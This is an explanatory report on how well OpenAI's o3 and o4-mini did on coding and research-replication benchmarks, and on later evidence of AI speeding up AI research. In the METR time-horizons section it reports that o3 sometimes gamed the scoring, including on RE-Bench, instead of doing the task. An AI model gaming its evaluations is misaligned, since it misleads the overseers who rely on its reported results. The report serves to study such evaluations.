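OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tasks that models still failed were faulty, and models had been trained on some of the answers.

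OpenAI looked for faulty tasks by running o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selecting 138 problems that the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found that 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable person.

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests insisted on details that the problem report never mentioned. One set of tests looked for a function with a particular name, so a correct repair that used another name failed.
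- In 18.8%, the tests covered extra features. One report described a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repairs of two others.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other flaws.

This comes to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a model that scored 71% would have solved about 85% of the sound tasks. The 85% figure is an upper estimate for o3, because o3 may have passed some of the faulty tasks on some attempts. The audit also left out the tasks that o3 solved consistently, so it would have missed most tests that were too lenient.

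The evidence of memorisation concerns later models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a setting that the problem report did not clearly ask for, and the model's chain of thought included the approximate software version that had introduced it. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem report for some tasks.

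OpenAI did not report the same check on o3 or o4-mini. These models had probably seen some of the answers too, because the code and its fixes had been public for years. Faulty tests would have lowered their scores, while memorisation would have raised them, and the published figures don't show which effect was larger. Neither effect matters much for the April verdict, because OpenAI did not count these results towards High.

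OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement, but then found similar problems in it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. The best models had passed 80.3% of the 731 public tasks, so they must have passed some of the broken ones. They could do so because some tests accept an incomplete repair, and because a model can sometimes guess or remember what an unfair test requires.

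OpenAI blames the source of the tasks. Developers write problem reports and tests for colleagues who can ask questions. They often write the tests for a fix to check that particular fix rather than any correct one. The same problems could affect a benchmark built from a company's internal code.

### Would the project have accepted the code?

A patch that passes the tests may still be unusable. METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. They worked on three of the benchmark's 12 projects and did not know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

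Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted, and they approved only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so that a model whose patches were approved as often as the human ones would score 100%. Even after this adjustment, the models' scores were on average 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

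Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke something elsewhere in the code or did not fix the reported problem, which means the automatic tests had missed real failures.

METR tested GPT-5 and four of Anthropic's models, but neither o3 nor o4-mini. If the average gap applied to o3, its 71% would fall to about 47%. The gap might be smaller for an assistant at OpenAI. The models in METR's study had one chance to submit a patch, whereas a researcher could send the work back with comments. METR also thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. And code for a one-off experiment doesn't need to be as tidy as code in a library that thousands of people use.

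METR's findings seem to conflict with OpenAI's on how reliable the tests are. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the automatic tests, they found a wrongly rejected patch for only 1 of 27 problems, but OpenAI's reviewers found serious flaws in more than half of the problems they examined. Much of the difference comes from the samples, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 kept failing, where faulty tests should be most common. OpenAI also asked whether a test could reject a correct repair, while METR's maintainers judged actual patches, which could be bad even when the test was unfair.

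### SWE-Lancer

SWE-Lancer consists of real freelance jobs, each with the fee the client paid. OpenAI used a set called Diamond, whose jobs were worth $500,800 in total. The jobs include new features, design work, bug fixes and performance improvements.

In the coding jobs, the model gets the code and a description of the problem, and must write the solution. Professional engineers wrote the tests, and each set went through three independent reviews. The tests operate the finished application through a web browser, as a user would. This is more realistic than testing one function at a time, because a repair has to work in the whole application.

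In the management tasks, the model reads several human-written proposals for solving the same problem and must pick the best. It earns the fee if its choice matches the correct answer.

o4-mini earned $56,375 from the coding jobs but no more than $14,250 from the management tasks, far less than any other model. In April 2025, OpenAI explained that o4-mini often misidentified the cause of a bug and so chose a proposal that did not fully fix it. In a later version of the system card, OpenAI gives a different reason, which is that the o4-mini models did not submit their answers in the required format.

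The formatting explanation fits the numbers better. o1 earned $137,125 from the management tasks, so they were worth at least that much, and o4-mini earned only about 10% of that. A model that picked proposals at random would do better on average, unless the typical task offered ten or more proposals. Even a weak judge of code should not do much worse than chance, so the low score is poor evidence about o4-mini's judgement. OpenAI also thinks that the o4-mini models might do better with further elicitation.

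o1's $137,125 was the highest score on the management tasks, ahead of the newer o3. OpenAI doesn't explain this. One possible reason is that choosing a proposal mostly requires reading and reasoning, so o3's better use of tools gave it less of an advantage than it had in coding. Chance may also have played a part, since each model had one attempt per task and OpenAI warns that results can vary a lot between runs.

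In July 2025, OpenAI corrected several faults in the benchmark that had affected the earnings and removed the need for an internet connection, which had been a major cause of variation. It then rescored the models, averaging three runs. The maximum possible earnings fell to $453,800. The launch candidate of o3 earned $86,100 without browsing. A helpful-only version with browsing earned $76,250, even though it had the highest success rate on the coding jobs, at 55%. It must have completed more of the lower-paying jobs and fewer of the higher-paying ones.

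Price is a useful measure of a job's worth to a client, but these clients mostly paid for ordinary application development. OpenAI's research engineers build and repair the software that trains and tests AI models. A model could be bad at designing web pages and still be very helpful with that work, or the reverse.

### OpenAI's own pull requests

The OpenAI PRs test uses changes that OpenAI employees made to the company's shared code. For each one, OpenAI restored the code to its state before the change. The model receives a written description of the change, edits the files using command-line tools and Python, and succeeds if its code passes hidden tests.

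o3 scored 44% and o4-mini 39%. OpenAI did not let the models browse the web during this test, because its internal code might have leaked. This also made it much harder for a model to look up an answer, and private code is less likely than open-source code to have public solutions that a model could memorise.

OpenAI says a key goal of its work in this category is to measure whether a model can automate a research engineer's job, and this test comes closest to doing that. But it leaves out much of the job. Someone else has already decided what to change and described it, and the model doesn't have to work out why an experiment gave a strange result, choose what to try next or persuade a colleague to approve the code. People also wrote hints for the tasks, and OpenAI doesn't say how much these revealed.

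There is no published human baseline. The employees completed the changes themselves, but they knew the code and could ask colleagues about it. Outsiders can't tell how far 44% is from an engineer's performance without knowing how long the changes took, or how often another engineer would pass the hidden tests using only the same description. Unfair tests might have lowered the models' scores here as well. OpenAI corrected the grading of a minority of the tasks before it tested o3-mini.

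### Were these results poor?

OpenAI argues that well-specified coding tasks are much simpler than the work of an autonomous research assistant, and this is reasonable for SWE-bench Verified. The original fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, and in every task someone had already noticed the problem and written it down. The benchmark was also never meant to detect the old framework's High level, since OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) links the ability it measures to Medium.

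But the High threshold doesn't require an autonomous assistant, and a researcher can specify tasks for a human assistant or a model. Fortune (2026) reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had met its goal of building an "automated research intern", which OpenAI defined as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction. An intern is less capable than the mid-career engineer that High requires, so meeting the goal didn't put a model at High. But it suggests that well-specified work is a larger part of research than OpenAI's argument in April 2025 implied.

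OpenAI also argued that the models performed poorly on more realistic or open-ended tests. The pull-request test should be one of these, because OpenAI's overview describes it as "real world ML research tasks", but o3 completed 44% of its tasks. In January, OpenAI had made almost the same remark about o3-mini, which completed none of the pull-request tasks.

An engineer who failed at more than half of their assigned changes would not last long. But if only the total help counts, as Mowshowitz reads the threshold, a model that fails this often can still be useful. Suppose that describing a change and checking the result takes a fraction c of the time a researcher would need to write the code, and that the researcher has to write it anyway if the model fails. If the model succeeds with probability p, the work takes on average

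c + (1 − p)

of the original time. With c at 20%, a model that succeeds 44% of the time reduces the coding time to 76%, while an engineer who succeeds 95% of the time reduces it to 25%. The model saves a useful amount of time in this example, but only about a third as much as the engineer. If describing and checking took more than 44% of the time, the model would be a net cost.

The pull-request score is therefore compatible with a below-High verdict, though "poorly" understates the result. OpenAI's later description of the threshold also makes the verdict easier to defend. In March 2026, when it ruled out High for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI summarised the threshold as equivalent to a high-performing mid-career research engineer. This summary leaves out the framework's reference to impact, which makes the threshold harder to meet.

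### What OpenAI uses now

OpenAI no longer uses any of the four tests to assess self-improvement. The table shows which of them appeared in the self-improvement section of selected system cards.

| Model | Interview questions | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Lancer | OpenAI PRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | No | Yes | Coding jobs only | Yes |
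| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | No | No | Coding jobs only | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | No | No | No | Similar test |
| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | No | No | No | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | No | No | No | No |

The pull-request test lasted longest. By March 2026, OpenAI was using a test called Monorepo-Bench, which it describes in almost the same words as the pull-request test. It dropped Monorepo-Bench four months later, saying the test was becoming saturated. If the two tests were about equally hard, models went from completing less than half of the code changes to completing most of them in little more than a year.

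For GPT-5, OpenAI also added a harder test, OpenAI-Proof Q&A, which uses 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. The model gets the code and the experiment's records and has to explain what went wrong. This is much closer to the open-ended work that OpenAI said was missing from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5's main reasoning model had the best score, at 2%.

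OpenAI later found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions, and it dropped the test in July 2026. As with SWE-bench Verified, some of the failures came from the test rather than the models, so the result was weaker evidence than it first seemed that models were far from High.

In one of the replacement tests, models try to find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. GPT-6 Astra solved 78% of them, below the indicative threshold for High, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

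## How well did the models replicate AI research papers?

PaperBench, the remaining test behind the self-improvement verdict, measures how well a model can replicate published AI research from scratch. o4-mini scored 24% and o3 scored 18%. These scores are low, but people with graduate training in machine learning averaged only 41% on three of the papers. o3 also scored lower than o1, an older model that it beat on most other tests.

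### The task

PaperBench contains 20 papers that the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning chose for talks or special mention. Starace, Jaffe and colleagues built the test at OpenAI and explain in *PaperBench* (2025) that they wanted work that could be reproduced on a single computer. They left out pure theory and any paper that needed new human data, a closed model such as GPT-4, or training spread over several machines. They approached 42 authors, and 20 agreed to help.

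A model receives the paper and some clarifications from its author. It has to write all the code for the experiments, plus a script that runs them, without looking at the original code. The testers then run the script on a fresh machine with one GPU, the kind of chip that trains AI models. This stops a model from getting credit for results it typed in by hand. A human expert would need at least several days for each paper.

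### How the items add up to a score

The team worked with an author of each paper to break the replication down into a tree of requirements. The branches end in pass-or-fail items, 8,316 across all the papers. A submission passes a code item if it seems to implement the relevant part of the work correctly, an execution item if the script ran that part, and a result item if the output agrees with the paper.

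Every item and branch has a weight that reflects its importance. A branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it:

score = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the score of each part and wᵢ is its weight. Take an invented paper with two branches:

| Branch (weight) | Code item | Execution item | Result item | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New method (3) | Pass, weight 2 | Pass, weight 1 | Fail, weight 1 | 3/4 = 75% |
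| Comparison with an older method (1) | Pass, weight 1 | Fail, weight 1 | None | 1/2 = 50% |

The submission scores (3 × 75% + 1 × 50%) / 4, or about 69%. The same code would still have scored 50% if the script had crashed at the start, so a PaperBench score is not the share of a paper's findings that a model replicated.

### The AI judge

An expert can take tens of hours to grade one attempt by hand, so Starace and colleagues used o3-mini instead, at about $66 per attempt. To grade each requirement, o3-mini reads it along with the paper and the most relevant files, then marks it pass or fail.

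The team checked the judge by grading attempts at five papers by hand and comparing the decisions. The judge's F1 score, a measure of agreement that accounts for both wrong passes and missed passes, was 0.83, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. Using o1 as the judge raised the score only to 0.84 and cost $830 per paper.

The judge was best at result items (0.94) and worst at code items (0.72), which earn models most of their points. If the judge is too generous or too strict about code, a model's score could shift by several points. The ranking could also change if the judge favours one model's way of writing. OpenAI doesn't say in the system card which judge graded o3 and o4-mini.

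### How much the scaffold mattered

Starace and colleagues first used a simple scaffold that let the model end its own run. Most models stopped early, with output stating that they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. The team then built a second scaffold that kept the model running until time ran out and prompted it to take one small step at a time.

| Model | Simple scaffold | Scaffold without early stopping |
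|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |

The change nearly doubled o1's score but lowered Claude's, so o1 overtook Claude. The team concluded that the new prompts suited OpenAI's o-series better. Raising o1's time limit from 12 hours to 36 made much less difference, bringing its score to 26.0%.

Starace and colleagues did not think these results were the most the models could achieve, and expected better scaffolds to raise them.

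### The human baseline

The team recruited eight people who had or were working towards a PhD in machine learning. Three people worked separately on each of four of the papers, and after a week only the best attempt at each paper continued. On the three papers where that attempt reached 48 hours of work, the human attempts averaged 41.4%, while o1 scored 26.6%.

The comparison favours the people in some ways. Their figure comes from the best of three attempts, each person worked on papers they felt confident about, and they could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT. But the High threshold describes a strong mid-career engineer, who would probably do better than a PhD student or recent graduate, so matching this baseline would not by itself have put a model at High.

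The breakdown by type of item shows where both the people and the models fell short.

| | Code | Execution | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human attempts, three papers | 72.4% | 20.4% | 8.9% |
| o1, 36 hours, all 20 papers | 42.4% | 7.4% | 1.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, simple scaffold, all 20 papers | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The models wrote a lot of plausible code but reproduced almost none of the findings. Their scripts ran for an average of 5.5 minutes of the 12 hours allowed, so many probably crashed or did only a small part of the work. The human participants did better on every type of item but also matched fewer than one in ten results.

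### What o3 and o4-mini scored

OpenAI ran the models with high reasoning effort and didn't let them browse the web, because information about the papers is online. It reports pass@1, which here means the average score for a single attempt at each paper. OpenAI doesn't say whether it made one attempt at each paper or averaged several.

| Model | PaperBench score |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% |
| o1 | 23% |
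| o3 | 18% |

The best human attempts scored about 1.7 times as high as o4-mini. OpenAI leaves this human baseline out of the system card, so a reader could easily assume that a competent person would score close to 100%. The comparison is rough because the human figure covers only three papers, but o1 scored about the same on those three as on the full set, which suggests that they were not unusually easy or hard.

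### Why did o3 score below an older model?

Chance is one possible reason. In the PaperBench study, o1's three runs through all 20 papers averaged 26.3%, 24.4% and 22.5%, with the same scaffold each time. On one paper, it scored 21%, 0% and 29%.

Judging by how much o1's scores varied on each paper, a single run through the test has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, and the difference between two models has a standard error of about 2.3 points. The one-point gap between o4-mini and o1 is therefore too small to distinguish from chance. If o3's scores varied about as much as o1's and OpenAI made one attempt per paper, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the five points between o3 and o1 about 3% of the time. Luck could explain o3's result, but it is not the most likely explanation.

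The set-up is a more likely explanation. OpenAI's 23% for o1 is close to the 24.4% that o1 scored with the second scaffold, so OpenAI probably used that scaffold or a similar one. Starace and colleagues developed its prompts before o3 came out, and their results show that prompts that help one model can hurt another. Changing the scaffold moved o1's score by 11 points, more than twice the gap between o1 and o3.

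The scoring may also have contributed. A model that writes rough code for every experiment can score higher than one that spends its time getting a few experiments to work. If o3 tended to do the latter, its better use of tools would have added little to its score. Separate scores for code, execution and results would help test this, but OpenAI published only the totals.

OpenAI doesn't explain the PaperBench result. It is weak evidence that o3 was the worse research engineer, because o3 did better than o4-mini on the company's own pull requests.

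### What can 20 papers show?

Starace and colleagues acknowledge that 20 papers is a small set, but point out that it contains thousands of separate requirements. These add less evidence than their number suggests, because requirements from the same paper tend to pass or fail together. A single bug can stop every experiment. Papers also count equally in the final average, even though one has 1,963 requirements and another has 69.

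o1's average on individual papers ranged from 10% to 47%. With that much variation, a model that scores 24% on these 20 papers might average anywhere from about 18% to 30% on a larger set of similar ones. This is precise enough to show that o4-mini was far from completing such projects, but not to separate models that are a few points apart.

PaperBench excludes papers that require training on many machines at once, which is how OpenAI trains its largest models. The result therefore also provides little evidence about how well the models could replicate that kind of research.

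### How close is replication to the threshold?

PaperBench is closer to a research engineer's work than fixing a reported bug is. The model has to understand a new method, plan a long project, build the software and get the experiments to run. It also has to work out what matters most, because it never sees the list of requirements. The low scores are good evidence that o3 and o4-mini could not reliably complete such a project alone, at least in OpenAI's set-up.

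PaperBench still leaves out much of the job. Somebody else has already chosen the problem, described a method and shown that it works. That may not matter much if the engineer described in the threshold mostly carries out other people's ideas. A bigger omission is working in a large existing codebase, as an engineer at OpenAI does. The model starts with no code, which makes the test harder because it has nothing to build on, but easier because it doesn't have to understand and fit in with other people's code.

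PaperBench also compares a model working alone with a person working separately, whereas the High threshold concerns how much a model helps researchers. Starace and colleagues did not measure how much the AI assistants helped the people who used them.

At first, o1 scored higher than the people it was compared with, because it wrote a lot of code within an hour while they were probably still reading the paper. Its score then hardly improved, and the people overtook it after about 24 hours of recorded work, which included experiments running unattended. Starting from o1's first hour of code might have saved a researcher a good part of a day, but checking and repairing it might have taken just as long, since so little of it ran properly.

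Starace and colleagues argue that a model with a high score would be capable of open-ended research. They don't argue that a model with a low score would be of little help, but OpenAI's verdict depends on something close to that claim.

### What happened to PaperBench later

OpenAI was still using PaperBench at the end of 2025, but with only ten of the papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. In November, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the best score of any of its models so far on this version, and in December GPT-5.2-Codex scored higher. OpenAI placed both models below High in self-improvement.

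Halving the number of papers makes the results noisier. If the later models varied as much as o1 did, the standard error of the difference between two single runs would rise from 2.3 to about 3.3 points. The scores also can't be compared with those from April, because the ten papers may be easier or harder than the full set.

Outside researchers often have even less to compare, since a full run is expensive. Starace and colleagues estimated that a 12-hour attempt with o1 costs $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20, before grading. They therefore released a cheaper version, PaperBench Code-Dev, which grades only the code items. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) used a subset of this version and stopped its agents after an hour. o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, against 24.4% on the full test. The correlation between the two scores was only 0.48, so a Code-Dev result is of little use for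 comparison with o3's 18%.

By February 2026, OpenAI had dropped PaperBench from its self-improvement tests. For GPT-5.3-Codex, it reported only a test based on pull requests and one on diagnosing past research problems. OpenAI didn't explain the change, but cost and contamination may have been reasons. Most of the papers' original code is online, and Starace and colleagues had warned that future models might learn solutions from it.

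OpenAI did not bring PaperBench back in the new set of tests it introduced in July 2026 or in the self-improvement tests for GPT-6 Astra in September. In November, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in self-improvement. It was the first model OpenAI had released at that level, as Mowshowitz noted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Without PaperBench scores for the models leading up to it, outsiders can't tell how far o4-mini's 24% was from the score a High model would get.

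A different replication test gives some idea of the progress since then. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, had agents reproduce biological AI models from published papers. OpenAI reports that a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra reached 83% of the published performance across six tasks, up from 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The test measures how well the reproduced models work, so its scores aren't comparable with PaperBench scores. But an agent can't do well on it with code that never runs, which is how the models of early 2025 earned most of their PaperBench points.

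## Is there direct evidence of how much the models sped up AI research?

OpenAI did not publish any measurement of how much o3 or o4-mini sped up its researchers, though the High threshold for self-improvement describes that effect. PaperBench, the four engineering tests and METR's pre-release evaluation all had a model work alone. The best trial of AI's effect on programmers mostly involved Anthropic's models. The most thorough attempts to measure AI's effect on a whole company's research came in late 2026.

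### METR's time horizons

Before the release, METR tested earlier versions of both models to estimate how long a task they could complete without help. It measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

1. METR times skilled people on each task.
2. It runs the model on the same tasks and records how often it succeeds.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.
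4. The model's time horizon is the human time at which the curve passes through 50%.

The curve is a logistic regression. If p is the chance of success and t is the human time, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b log₂ t,

where a and b are the values that best fit the results. At p = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(a/b).

METR found a time horizon of about 1 hour 30 minutes for o3 and 1 hour 15 minutes for o4-mini. OpenAI reports that the models' capabilities exceeded both those of other public models and METR's projections from earlier trends.

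A model fails half the time on tasks as long as its time horizon, which is too often for a researcher who wants to hand over a task without checking on it. If the odds of success halved each time the task length doubled, raising them from even to four to one, or 80%, would require tasks a quarter as long, which for o3 means about 22 minutes. This rate is hypothetical, but METR's published 80% horizons are also much shorter than its 50% ones.

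In some attempts, o3 gamed the scoring instead of doing the task. METR scored these attempts as zero when the gaming succeeded, so they did not inflate the time horizon. If an assistant did the same at work, researchers would have to spend time checking whether each reported improvement was real.

The evaluation also used RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research-engineering problems. In one problem, the model has to make a GPU operation run faster. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* explains that METR designed the problems so that most human experts can make progress in eight hours. METR tested o3 and o4-mini on five of the problems. o3 did worse on these five than some other models, although it had the best result on the broader suite of almost 200 tasks. Five problems are too few to conclude much from o3's lower result.

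OpenAI's summary of METR's work mentions RE-Bench only as an example of o3 gaming the scoring. It doesn't describe how the models compared with human experts, which would have been the most relevant result for the self-improvement threshold.

METR did not consider its results a sign that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, though it added that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a model after training. Its conclusion about o3 is compatible with OpenAI's verdict, but it concerns catastrophic risk rather than how much the models help researchers.

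The tasks are also tidier than research. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin points out, drawing largely on METR's own caveats, that a program can score every task, no task involves working with anyone else, and few require economical use of a scarce resource. AI research differs most on the last point, since researchers compete for computing power and a badly planned experiment can waste a lot of it. A model with a 90-minute time horizon on such tasks could speed up research a lot or hardly at all, depending on how people use it.

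### Turning a success rate into a speed-up

On OpenAI's own pull requests, o3 completed 44% of the changes, but that might save a researcher little time. Suppose, using invented numbers for everything except the 44%, that coding takes up 40% of the researcher's time, that o3 attempts every coding task, and that checking each attempt takes a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand. If the researcher does the task by hand whenever o3 fails, o3 saves about 8% of the researcher's total time.

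Coding then takes 81% of the original time (25% for checking and 56% for the tasks that o3 failed). A 40-hour week with 16 hours of coding shrinks to about 37 hours, a speed-up of 1.08. In general,

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f(p − c)),

where f is the share of time spent coding, p is the success rate and c is the cost of checking as a share of the time to do the task.

| Change to the example | Speed-up |
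|---|---|
| None | 1.08 |
| Coding takes 80% of the time instead of 40% | 1.18 |
| The model completes 88% of tasks instead of 44% | 1.34 |
| Checking costs half as much (12.5%) | 1.14 |
| Checking costs twice as much (50%) | 0.98 |

Doubling the success rate has the largest effect. Raising it by one percentage point helps as much as reducing checking by one percentage point, but the success rate has more room to improve.

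The share of time a researcher spends coding limits how much a coding model can speed up their work. If coding takes 40% of the week, a model that did all of it instantly and perfectly would make the researcher only 1.67 times as fast. Mowshowitz guessed that a strong assistant would speed up work by 50% to 100%. In this example, a 50% speedup would require the success rate to exceed checking time (as a share of the time needed to code by hand) by 83 percentage points, but the difference for o3 is 19 points.

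The example understates the speed-up in one respect, because researchers can choose which tasks to delegate. Suppose o3 completes 80% of the easier half of the tasks and 8% of the harder half, which still averages 44%. A researcher who could tell which tasks were easier and delegated only those would get a speed-up of 1.12 instead of 1.08.

The calculation also leaves out any help with reading papers, interpreting results or planning experiments, and any experiments that nobody would have tried without the model. Including these would raise the figure, while including time spent waiting for computing power would lower it. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that o3 had the impact of a good engineer, but it can't replace measuring the effect on real researchers.

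### A trial with experienced developers

The best measurement from the period comes from a randomised trial of software developers, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR ran the trial between February and June 2025 and paid 16 developers $150 an hour to work on large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years.

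Each developer listed real tasks, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and recorded how long they spent on each.

The developers defined their tasks before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive just by producing longer code or splitting one change into several. Earlier field studies that counted lines of code or completed changes could have overstated productivity for these reasons.

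The researchers measured

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time without AI) − 1,

and found that S was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. The developers were slower when they could use AI. The difference in the raw averages was larger still, at 34%, but the tasks with AI happened to be somewhat harder. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' own forecasts of how long each task would take.

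The developers mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor Pro. They could choose other models, and o3 came out partway through the trial, but the 19% figure isn't a measurement of o3 or o4-mini.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting, and reviewing the AI's output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. They also knew their projects so well that there was less for AI to add.

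In the worked example for o3, coding takes 19% less time, but in the trial it took 19% more. The numbers match by coincidence, and accepting a suggestion isn't the same as completing a task. Still, the comparison shows that a model can be useful on a substantial minority of attempts and slow people down overall.

The result may apply to OpenAI's researchers when they change large, shared code that they know well. It is less likely to apply when they write a small program for a new experiment, because Becker and colleagues thought AI might help much more with new projects and unfamiliar code.

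The developers also misjudged the effect. They predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced it by 20%. OpenAI could have asked its staff whether o3 made them faster, but they might have said it did even if it had slowed them down.

### The repeat

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers completed more than 800 tasks.

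| | First trial | Second trial, returning developers | Second trial, new developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of developers | 16 | 10 | 47 |
| AI used | Mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | Latest tools, models not named | Latest tools, models not named |
| Change in time with AI | +19% | −18% | −4% |
| Confidence interval | +2% to +39% | −38% to +9% | −15% to +9% |

METR mentions the growing use of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, but does not report which models the developers ran in them. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then, so this trial isn't a test of o3 or o4-mini either.

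Both intervals in the second trial include zero, and METR considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand, and one completed none of the tasks they had to do without AI. The lower pay of $50 an hour probably made the problem worse.

The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that benefit most, and METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimate. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard for them to record how long a task took.

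### Measuring the effect on a whole company

A trial of separate tasks can miss effects on the whole organisation, such as a team running more experiments or waiting for computers. More recently, AI companies have tried to measure their research as a whole.

AI developers often start by asking their staff. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and cited its own finding that people answer similar surveys inaccurately.

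By October 2026, Anthropic employees who used the company's best internal model reported being around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimated that the company's overall pace of progress had about doubled. Some of that difference could be real, since a researcher who codes much faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

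Output counts are more objective but also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as before AI. Thomas Kwa argues in an article listed in METR's *Notes* that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies coding agents alone made individual researchers more than twice as productive, a far smaller gain than the eightfold increase in merged code.

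Google DeepMind combined several measures in an October 2026 report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The Russian technology site iXBT describes them in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026):

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Production code written by AI | More than 75% |
| Code changes handed over entirely to an agent | 7.5% in April 2026, 11.9% in September |
| Code changes that still needed human work | About 88% |
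| Growth in an index of 92 capability tests | 0.118 points a month since April 2026, against 0.091 before |

The company also surveyed 12 senior staff. It concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated its research from end to end, and that people were still essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why training had gone wrong.

Google DeepMind found no clear acceleration even though AI wrote most of the code, which is a good reason not to treat the amount of AI-written code as a measure of research speed. But the evidence doesn't rule out a moderate effect. The index grew about 30% faster after 1 April, though the difference was not statistically significant. Argon was above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

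Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression at the end of November. According to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, he said recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop later AI, had sped up model development. The article gives no measurement to support this, so the October report is better evidence, at least for the period it covers.

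METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, found a larger effect. METR had 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviewed about 15 staff. It found that Anthropic's scores on a capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but stressed that this share was very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

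Outsiders can't check much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz quotes METR as saying that the public version omits most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it.

### Falling pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a different measure of progress in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. He reports how well OpenAI's models predict the company's own code after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. OpenAI keeps this code out of the training data for this purpose.

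The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and later to about 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

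The loss began to fall much more steeply in 2026. OpenAI's figures measure the pace of one part of AI research, but they don't show why it changed. OpenAI attributes most of the acceleration to long-term research and investment in computing, and a smaller part to automation. It adds that AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models. To estimate AI's impact from the acceleration, someone would have to work out how fast the loss would have fallen without AI's help.

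### What could OpenAI have measured in April 2025?

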